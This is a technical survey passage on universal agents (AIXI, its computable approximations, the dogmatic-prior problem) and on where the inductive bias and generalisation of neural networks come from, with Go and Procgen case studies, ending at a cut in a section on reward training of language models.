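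In a hypothetical building with 1,000 switch panels, each panel has its own noiseless linear reward rule. An agent works at a different panel each day, plays one round a second, and can store only one panel's 124 weights. If it stops learning after the first panel, its knowledge is right for only one panel in 1,000. If it starts again each morning, it needs about two minutes, or 0.14% of the day, to learn the new panel, so it loses very little by forgetting the previous one.

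Lewandowski and colleagues want a setting in which the world is bigger than the agent, however large the agent is. They place the agent inside the environment, as a finite part of a computation that can simulate any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent's objective is *interactivity*, which is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. Formally, interactivity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the future behaviour minus its Kolmogorov complexity given the past behaviour. Since no program can compute this in general, they instead take the error of a predictor that stops learning now and subtract the error of one that continues learning.

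The paper proves that an agent maximising this quantity is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost immediately from the definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the agent scores zero. The proof doesn't cover agents that maximise an ordinary reward, and some of those lose nothing by stopping. For example, an agent that stays at one panel with a fixed rule can stop learning once it knows the rule. In the building with 1,000 panels, an agent that stops learning does worse because it can't store all the rules and has to move between panels.

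Lewandowski and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can sustain this kind of learning. The agent observed only its own actions, so it had to keep producing behaviour that was new to its predictor but learnable. Deep ReLU networks failed to sustain this, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks succeeded, and adding layers raised their scores considerably.

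## Computable approximations to the universal agent

Theorists can also start from an agent with no limits on memory or computation and ask how closely a bounded agent can imitate it. The best-known such unlimited agent is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Like the agent Inq, AIXI can make predictions about situations it has never encountered. But no computer can run it, and its behaviour depends heavily on the programming language that defines its prior.

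### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats each possible environment as a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. It discards every program whose output doesn't match its history.
2. It gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−length).
3. For each possible continuation of the history, it adds up the weights of the programs that would produce it.
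4. It works backwards from the last step it cares about, taking the best action at each step and averaging over what it might observe.

If it looks two steps ahead, it picks the action a₁ that gives the largest value of

Σ over x₁ of [the maximum over a₂ of Σ over x₂ of (r₁ + r₂) × W(a₁x₁a₂x₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are what the agent might observe, including the rewards r₁ and r₂, and W is the total weight from the third step. Looking further ahead adds more maxima and sums.

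Suppose AIXI has played 1,000 rounds at the panel of 30 switches, and a 100-bit program for the rule "Action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1" fits them all. A 120-bit program that changes to a different rule after round 1,000 fits them too. Its weight is 2^20 times smaller, so AIXI favours the first program by about a million to one.

The universal prior also limits AIXI's prediction errors. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of Hutter's bound on the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Their expected total over the agent's whole life is at most K × ln 2, where K is the complexity of the true environment in bits. For a 500-bit environment the total is at most 347, however long the agent lives. But the bound only covers predictions about the actions the agent takes, and the agent may stay wrong about the others.

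AIXI picks its actions to maximise expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. It is therefore optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher average. It can still do badly in a particular environment, for example if its first action leads irreversibly to a bad state.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

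Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π earns there. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, which spares them from choosing a discount factor. They leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run such a test, and because most of those environments have little structure to learn.

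AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same prior and the same way of adding up rewards as the score does. Neither the score nor AIXI is computable. The score depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate. AIXI depends on the total weight of the programs that would produce each continuation, and because of the halting problem, no program can always determine whether another program will ever print the required output.

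### Is "approximately AIXI" a coherent goal?

An uncomputable ideal could still guide practical work if a program could get progressively closer to it. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, meaning that some program produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though we may never know when they have settled.

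AIXI in its usual form is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie. Another is that the usual definition of value for an unlimited lifetime assumes that the environment never stops producing observations. Leike and Hutter changed that definition and accepted any action within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, so approximating AIXI is a coherent goal.

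A high Legg–Hutter score is easier to approximate, at least in theory. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a discounted version of the score and shows that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such a policy looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table, and discounting makes later actions unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table covering 459 steps is enough to get within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even with only two possible observations at each step, that table has more than 10^138 entries, and no general method exists for filling it in.

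A small shortfall in the score also guarantees little about a policy's performance in any one environment. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), so earning nothing there lowers a policy's score by at most that much. A useful approximation has to be near-optimal after each history, judged by beliefs updated on that history.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program must also output an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that these proofs show never overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action suggested by the one with the highest estimate.

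Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* always has an estimate at least as high as that of any such program. Its running time per action is of order

t × 2^l

There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, a length too short for anything sophisticated. A computer that ran a trillion of them a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The agent must also search for proofs, which Hutter expects to take much longer.

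The guarantee is also limited because AIXI*tl* ranks programs by the reward they can *prove* they will earn, so it may pass over one that acts well but can't justify its actions. Hutter acknowledged this, and that some good programs might be unable to continue a plan another program started.

### Trees instead of programs

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation, now usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts. Exact planning is infeasible even on the switch panel, where 4 actions, 2^30 settings and two possible rewards give 2^33 combinations per round, or about 6 × 10^29 branches over three rounds. Their agent instead uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates a limited number of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

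For prediction, *context-tree weighting* replaces the mixture of all programs. It predicts each bit of the agent's experience from the bits just before it. It averages over tree models that look back different distances, up to a fixed maximum, and gives more weight to simpler trees. The computation time per bit grows only in proportion to that maximum.

Three of the test problems show the scale of this work. In the first, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The second is Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which the players can only pass or bet. In the third, the agent searches for a goal in a 4 × 4 grid. The agent looked back at most 32, 42 and 96 bits respectively, and planned 4, 2 and 12 steps ahead. With enough computation, it could learn to act optimally in all three.

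The trees are much less general than programs. The method favours simple trees, but a rule that can be written as a short program may need a huge tree. Suppose the agent records each round on the panel as the 30 switches in order, then its action and the reward. To predict the reward from switch 7, a tree has to branch on switches 8 to 30 first, because they come between switch 7 and the reward. The one-line rule about switch 7 then needs 2^25, or about 34 million, separate branches, and the agent has to learn each from its own data.

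### AIQI

AIXI and its earlier approximations learn a model of the environment and use it to predict what will happen. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that learns no such model. AIQI predicts its future reward directly from its history and each possible next action, using a Bayesian mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

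The agent doesn't know the reward over the next H steps until those steps are over. Kim and Lee therefore use several predictors in rotation, each of which records a result only once every N steps, when all the rewards for that result are known.

AIQI's shortfall provably stays below any chosen ε eventually, with probability 1, in every environment of its class. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem's conditions are met if the agent predicts rewards 66 steps ahead, sorts the totals into 1,000 levels, rotates 104 predictors and acts at random once in 1,000 steps. The theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes.

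The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture must contain the correct predictor for the agent's own future reward. This requirement is circular, because the reward depends on how the agent will act, which depends on the mixture. One known way to meet it uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The theorem therefore applies to an ordinary computer program with a convenient set of predictors only if that set happens to meet the condition. The theorem also doesn't make AIQI safe, since an agent that never stops acting at random will eventually press the red button from the earlier example.

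AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another agent's experience. Kim and Lee describe a task that gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step of an episode. Starting with any other action guarantees a smaller reward, say 0.3. Suppose the records come from an agent that usually switches away from action 1 before the episode ends, so the reward for episodes that begin with action 1 averaged only 0.15. AIQI then rates action 1 as a bad way to start, though it could get a reward of 1 by choosing action 1 at every step. AIXI doesn't have this problem here, because it learns how the environment works and plans its own actions.

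Kim and Lee also tested a computable version that uses context trees. On the three small problems above, averaged over eight runs, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same running time because it does not simulate futures. To keep the tests short, they had reduced the number of futures MC-AIXI-CTW simulated in the grid, so the results show an advantage when computation is limited but do not show that the new version can reach a higher maximum reward.

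### The choice of universal machine

All of these definitions depend on a *universal machine*, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of language matters relatively little for prediction, because changing it adds only a fixed number of errors. But Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts, contrary to Hutter's 2003 claim that AIXI depends on it only slightly.

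Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable policy, such as "always choose action 1", and an ordinary universal mixture. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. The result is still a universal prior, since every computable environment has some weight.

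If ε is 0.1, the agent assigns a 91% probability to deviating leading to permanent ruin. Deviating is worth at most 0.091, so the agent never deviates while it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. On the panel where switch 7 determines the rewarded action, "always choose action 1" earns 0.5 a round, so an AIXI with this prior would get half the possible reward forever. Experience can't correct it, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as it obeys.

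The language behind this prior can look ordinary. Leike and Hutter estimate that a program written for the original machine needs only about four extra bits to run on the rigged one. Losing four bits of prior weight adds at most four bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it can make AIXI lose half its reward at every step.

The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on a test built with another, and any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets nearly the top score under some machine. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because some environment always rewards exactly what that policy does. The older result that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies.

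*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity itself, objecting to the use of Occam's razor to justify the measure. But the dogmatic prior is a problem even for people who accept Occam's razor.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall tends to zero whichever machine defines its prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable version. Like any agent with such a guarantee, BayesExp must keep trying things that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

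Another option is to find a *natural* machine that rules out rigged languages. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, by looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. We could instead require that our machine and a trusted reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but then we have to justify the reference machine. The dogmatic prior also shows that a few bits are enough to rig a language.

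Genewein and colleagues suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that the practical answer may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a predictor on it. The data would then largely determine the prior. This seems the most promising remedy for a bounded agent, though it replaces the question of which language to use with the question of which data to collect. Data with no examples of anyone safely deviating from a custom can't show that deviating is safe.

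### Pretraining as approximate universal induction

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the Legg–Hutter score to argue that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the top. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they get more computation. But they say that in brute-force versions, computation must grow very rapidly for intelligence to grow linearly. In AIXI*tl*, for example, each extra bit of program length doubles the running time. They estimate that the effective computation available to AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, brute-force search would gain a little over three bits of program length a year.

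The continuum also depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action determines whether the agent receives the highest reward or no reward forever after. On that machine, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

Large neural networks might offer an approximation that needs much less computation. Developers *pretrain* a language model by adjusting it to minimise its log loss on a huge collection of text, which is equivalent to compressing the text as well as possible. Genewein and colleagues argue that we can regard this as universal compression with limited resources. They cite Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) for the idea that such training could, in principle, reach the universal limit.

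A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We train a network on sequences of tosses, each from one coin, without telling it about the two kinds. After a single head, the prediction with the lowest average log loss is an 82% chance of another head, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. A network that minimises its loss therefore behaves like a Bayesian mixture over coins without calculating one. If random programs instead of coins produced the training sequences, the ideal network would reproduce Solomonoff's predictor.

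That result is proven only for a network with unlimited capacity and perfect training. For real models, parts of the argument are conjecture. Text on the internet isn't the output of random programs, so a model trained on it approximates a mixture over whatever produced the text. A model with low average loss can also make large errors in rare situations, which may be the ones that matter to an agent. And if pseudorandom functions exist, there are short programs that no efficient learner can learn, so no training method would make a bounded predictor fully universal.

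To turn a predictor into an agent, Genewein and colleagues suggest adding planning. They cite research such as Kim and Lee's as evidence that the predictor could take over most of AIXI's work. They leave open how far today's agents, or models trained further with rewards, do anything similar. They call their argument neither complete nor conclusive, and say this kind of theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

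AIXI also differs from real agents in that it can't consider a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and that can model other agents like themselves. Its construction uses reflective oracles too, so it handles self-reference but not limited computation. No theorem yet gives the Legg–Hutter score that a network of a given size, trained on given data, will reach.

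## Where the inductive bias of neural networks comes from

A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so its hypothesis class rules out very little. Yet networks trained on real data usually do well on new examples of the same kind, so they must favour some of the rules that fit their data over others. Researchers have looked for the source of this inductive bias in the network's architecture, in the way its weights determine what it computes, in the training procedure and in the data.

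### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, using the same training settings as for the true labels. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, error on new images rose with the share corrupted and approached 90%, the error rate of guessing.

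The hypothesis class is the same whether the labels are true or random, so its size can't explain why the network generalises in one case and not in the other. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training can't be searching a much smaller class either, because a network limited to a small class couldn't fit random labels, and networks fit them with close to zero training error.

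Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that much simpler models behave in the same way. One is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial uses almost nothing but its first two terms. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that excludes none.

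### Why a simple fit earns a guarantee

A soft preference can support a mathematical guarantee. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Suppose h gets a share R̂(h) of n independent training examples wrong, and let R(h) be its error rate on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

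R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The proof starts with a single hypothesis, for which the chance that the training error is more than t below the true error is at most e^(−2nt²). We set this expression equal to δP(h), the chance of failure we allow for hypothesis h, and solve for t, which gives the square root. The allowed chances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the hypotheses at once.

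If P is the universal prior, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the hypothesis h in bits. That complexity is at most the size of any compressed file that stores h.

Suppose an agent at the panel of 30 switches has seen the rewarded action in 10,000 random settings. A 100-bit program for the rule "action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1" fits them all. With δ at 0.05, the bound limits its error in new settings to 6%. If the rewarded actions are random instead, a program that reproduces them needs about 20,000 bits. That program also fits all 10,000 settings, but the bound only limits its error in new settings to 83%, which is higher than the error from guessing.

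The prior doesn't have to be correct, and the training algorithm doesn't have to use it. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a distribution Q of hypotheses by replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, we don't need to count the digits that distinguish them.

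Researchers can store a network in a small file by training only a few thousand numbers, each of which shifts all the network's weights in a fixed random direction, and then rounding those numbers. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this kind in 2022 to prove that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

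These bounds explain why a compressible network generalises, but not why training finds a compressible one. They also apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data.

### Bounds for large language models

A generalisation bound is *non-vacuous* if it guarantees better performance than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the progress of such bounds, which first covered small networks, then limited error to 40.9% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and later covered language models as large as LLaMA2. Most of these bounds rely on storing the weights with fewer digits, but the file is still large if there are billions of weights.

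*Requential Coding* (2026) stores instructions for repeating a training run, instead of the weights themselves. In that run, a "student" network learns from text generated by a "teacher" network. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the student, so a piece of text takes few bits to send if the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. The code's length therefore depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has. When models of various sizes are trained on the same two billion tokens (words or parts of words), the larger models have both better guarantees and better actual performance. Larger models therefore seem to find solutions that are more compressible relative to how well they fit.

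*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to language models trained further with automatically checkable rewards. The complexity penalty in its bound covers only the change in the weights, because the pretrained model was fixed before the new training began. Pretraining thus serves as a prior, and when a new skill needs only a small change to the model, relatively few examples are enough for a tight guarantee.

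### Shared weights

The clearest architectural bias is *convolution*, which many image-recognition networks use. For example, a layer might detect six kinds of local pattern in a picture of 28 × 28 pixels. For each kind, it slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. Each filter uses the same nine weights at every position, so the layer has 54 weights in total. A layer with a separate weight for each connection between the same 784 inputs and 4,704 outputs would have about 3.7 million.

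When a convolutional network learns to detect an edge in the top left corner of a picture, it can also detect that edge everywhere else, including places where no training picture had one. If the picture shifts, the convolutional layer's output shifts with it, except at the borders.

Suppose the 30 switches are in a row, and action 2 earns a reward whenever three neighbouring switches are all on. A filter with three weights can learn this pattern at one position and apply it at all 28. But if only switch 7 matters, the filter doesn't help, because a later layer still has to learn which position is important.

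Other parts of an architecture favour other properties. According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), depth favours complicated functions composed of simpler ones. Attention, the central operation in most language models, treats its inputs the same way regardless of their order.

Wilson argues that a soft preference for such symmetries is usually better than a strict rule, since real data may have them only approximately. In experiments Wilson cites, networks that preferred rotational symmetry did about as well on molecules, which have it exactly, as networks that enforced it. They did much better than the strict networks on data with only approximate symmetry.

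A vision network can generalise even on data that suit it badly. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. The networks must also have had a more general bias towards simple rules.

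Choosing the architecture takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples. They say that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's true error will exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points. The formula above gives a tighter bound of 2.4 points.

### From random weights to simple functions

A more general bias can arise because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose each weight is a single bit. If a function requires particular values for only 20 weights and the rest can be anything, one in 2^20 random settings computes it. If it requires particular values for 100 weights, only one in 2^100 does. Functions that need less information to specify therefore come up far more often among random settings.

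Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their ten-layer network labelled each of the 128 seven-bit strings 0 or 1, so there were 2^128 possible labellings. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which labelling each produced. The probability of a labelling fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased, which they estimated with a standard compression method.

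Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened the bias. Networks with the stronger and the weaker bias were trained on 64 of the strings until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the true labelling was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the labellings that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

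The weaker bias was still enormous in absolute terms, since the simplest labellings were about 10^25 times more likely than the average one. It was too weak because the number of labellings with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to produce a simple labelling as a complex one. When α is 0.9, labellings that are 80 bits more complex are 256 times more likely as a group, so a network that fits its training data will probably do so with a complex labelling.

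Changing the initial weights might also have changed how training works. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' labellings using only random sampling and the training data, and the predictions matched the main trends. They found a similar pattern on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, though these problems are too large for the same calculation.

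Untrained language models have a weaker preference for simplicity, at least by one crude measure. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each of several versions of the language model GPT-2. They measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The average was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, 98.00 for an untrained model and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The difference between the untrained model and random sequences is statistically certain, but training had an effect at least 100 times as large. The average can hide a strong preference for very simple sequences, because they are so rare that making them many times more likely hardly changes it.

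### How much gradient descent contributes

Developers find good weights by *gradient descent* rather than by drawing them at random. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples for each change.

Wilson thinks that good generalisation does not require the biases of stochastic training. On this view, known as the *volume hypothesis*, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well vastly outnumber those that fit but generalise badly, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) supports this with evidence that solutions built to fit the training data but generalise badly occupy much smaller volumes than those that generalise well.

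Wilson cites two experiments. In one, gradient descent did nearly as well when each update used the whole training set as when it used random batches. This shows that random batches aren't essential, but the method was still gradient descent. The other experiment used "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the training data, and got competitive results. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein later found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier result to details of the set-up.

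In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to resolve the conflict. Guessing becomes hopeless beyond a few dozen examples, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had at least about 76,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table gives the smallest network's percentage accuracy on new images. "Random" means a typical setting that fits all the training images.

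| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over random settings generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. It does shrink in percentage points. Measured as a ratio of errors, it still shrinks for images of clothing but grows for images of digits, where random settings make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

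In at least one setting, gradient descent provably generalises better than guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that fill in a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, where every row of the table is a combination of the same few patterns. Gradient descent is known to do well on this problem, but they proved that guess and check gets worse as the network's layers get wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data.

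With linear layers, this happens because the entries of a random table produced by a very wide network are almost independent. As with a tabular learner, the measurements then carry no information about the rest of the table. Adding layers has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check eventually becomes perfect as layers are added to a linear network with suitably scaled weights.

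The evidence favours the view that the inductive bias comes from both a built-in preference for simple functions and the training procedure. The built-in preference explains why a network with far more weights than examples need not overfit, and Wilson is right that other flexible models share this property. But Wilson's evidence doesn't show that gradient descent is unnecessary, and it clearly improves accuracy in the experiments with a few hundred images. Nobody can run the same comparison on a large language model, but Mingard and colleagues, who emphasise the built-in preference, suspect that biases from the training procedure account for much of the recent progress in such models.

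### What the training data supply

A preference for simplicity helps only if the data have structure. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary file compressor. After they shuffled the data, which keeps the same symbols but destroys their order, the compressed file was 837 megabytes. Shuffling a collection of recorded speech increased its compressed size from 8.36 to 9.69 gigabytes.

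Compressibility doesn't measure how much a learner with limited computation can take from the data, however. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets X and runs within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The second term measures what remains unpredictable. A pseudorandom rule for the switch panel has almost no epiplexity for an efficient learner, which can do no better than treat the rewards as random.

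We can roughly estimate epiplexity from a training run as the area between the model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per word to 3 over a million words and then levels off, the model has absorbed about 500,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues also use the student-and-teacher code described above, which is slower but more rigorous.

One test of the idea used rows of 64 cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A language model had to predict each row after 48 steps. Under one rule it soon predicted perfectly, so it had little to learn. Under a second it made no progress. Under a third it kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a bounded learner can learn from the data it generates.

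A bounded learner may even need a longer program than the one that produced its data. With the third rule, a network that can't work through all the steps has to learn which patterns move along the row and what happens when they collide. A network given enough computation to work through the intermediate steps apparently found the short rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped suddenly. An agent with little time to compute may have no use for the shortest correct description of the world, and its best available model may be a long list of approximate regularities.

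The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the position arose, and gives the data higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from this order were as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the other order, and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

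Ordinary text also had higher epiplexity than images in their comparison. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The difference may help explain why pretraining on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But epiplexity measures only how much structure a model learns, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular new task.

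### When the simplest rule is wrong

A learner that prefers simple rules can settle on one that is too simple, because a simpler rule often fits by luck when there are few examples. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the labelling that strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the true one.

A rule may be short to write down but hard for a network to carry out. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. They therefore cannot run many short algorithms that need more steps, and may instead learn a shortcut that works on the training examples but generalises badly.

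More data from the same source doesn't always correct the mistake. Suppose action 2 earns a reward when an odd number of switches 3, 8 and 20 are on. While the agent is learning, a technician happens to turn on switch 7 in exactly those settings. The rule "take action 2 if switch 7 is on" fits the data perfectly and is simpler than the true rule, so the agent adopts it. The rule passes every test on settings from the same period but fails when the technician leaves. The compression bound still holds, because it only covers settings from the same source as the training data.

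*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to problems that took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades. It proposes training a small, weak network first. If it does well on a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

This advice depends on already knowing that the problem is hard. On a panel where switch 7 determines the reward, it would lower the agent's confidence in the correct rule. To tell the two rules apart, the agent needs settings where they predict different rewards, and one is enough if the rewards aren't noisy.

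## How trained agents perform in situations they have not met

### Go positions

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that its strongest version played 29 million games in 40 days. At 250 moves a game, it met at most about 7 billion positions. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so the program met roughly one in 3 × 10^160 of them. It also examined around 1,600 possible future positions before each move, but counting those raises the share only to about one in 2 × 10^157.

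AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier, superhuman version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. A tabular learner would have had no learned values for the positions it reached soon after the opening. In Go, at least, an agent can play strongly after meeting only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

The fraction overstates the achievement, however. Most legal positions are scatterings of stones that no sensible game would produce. The opponent in those 100 games was a closely related program with a similar style, so the test games resembled the training games. AlphaGo Zero also had the rules built in, and much of its strength came from looking ahead during play. Its neural network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program.

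*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) shows that a strong Go program can fail when its games stop resembling the ones it trained on. The paper describes opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level. These opponents were poor Go players in general, but they steered KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts could use the same strategy without a computer's help.

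### New levels of the same games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, and it can produce practically unlimited levels. Researchers can therefore control what an agent has met by training it on a fixed number of levels, then test it on new ones.

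The games are deterministic, so an agent that always played the same level could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. Agents trained on few levels learned a good deal that was useful only on those levels, and they scored much worse on new ones. Closing the gap between scores on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, adding levels eventually improved scores on the training levels too. Larger networks needed less experience and generalised better, so the number of levels required depends on the learner as well as the game.

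Ten thousand levels is a tiny share of what the generator can produce, though far more than a person would need. The new levels come from the same generator and follow the same rules, as the compression bounds for neural networks require. Procgen shows that agents can learn to ignore details that vary between training levels, but it doesn't test whether they can cope with a rule that never appeared in training.

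### What a pretrained model contributes to exploration

The Procgen agents started with random weights, whereas developers of language models start from a pretrained network and train it further with rewards. We can treat the reward training as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is the action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so an agent that chose tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. A pretrained model produces responses that look like proofs, and some of them may be correct.

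Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much this helps. In their setting the agent maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their *coverage coefficient* is

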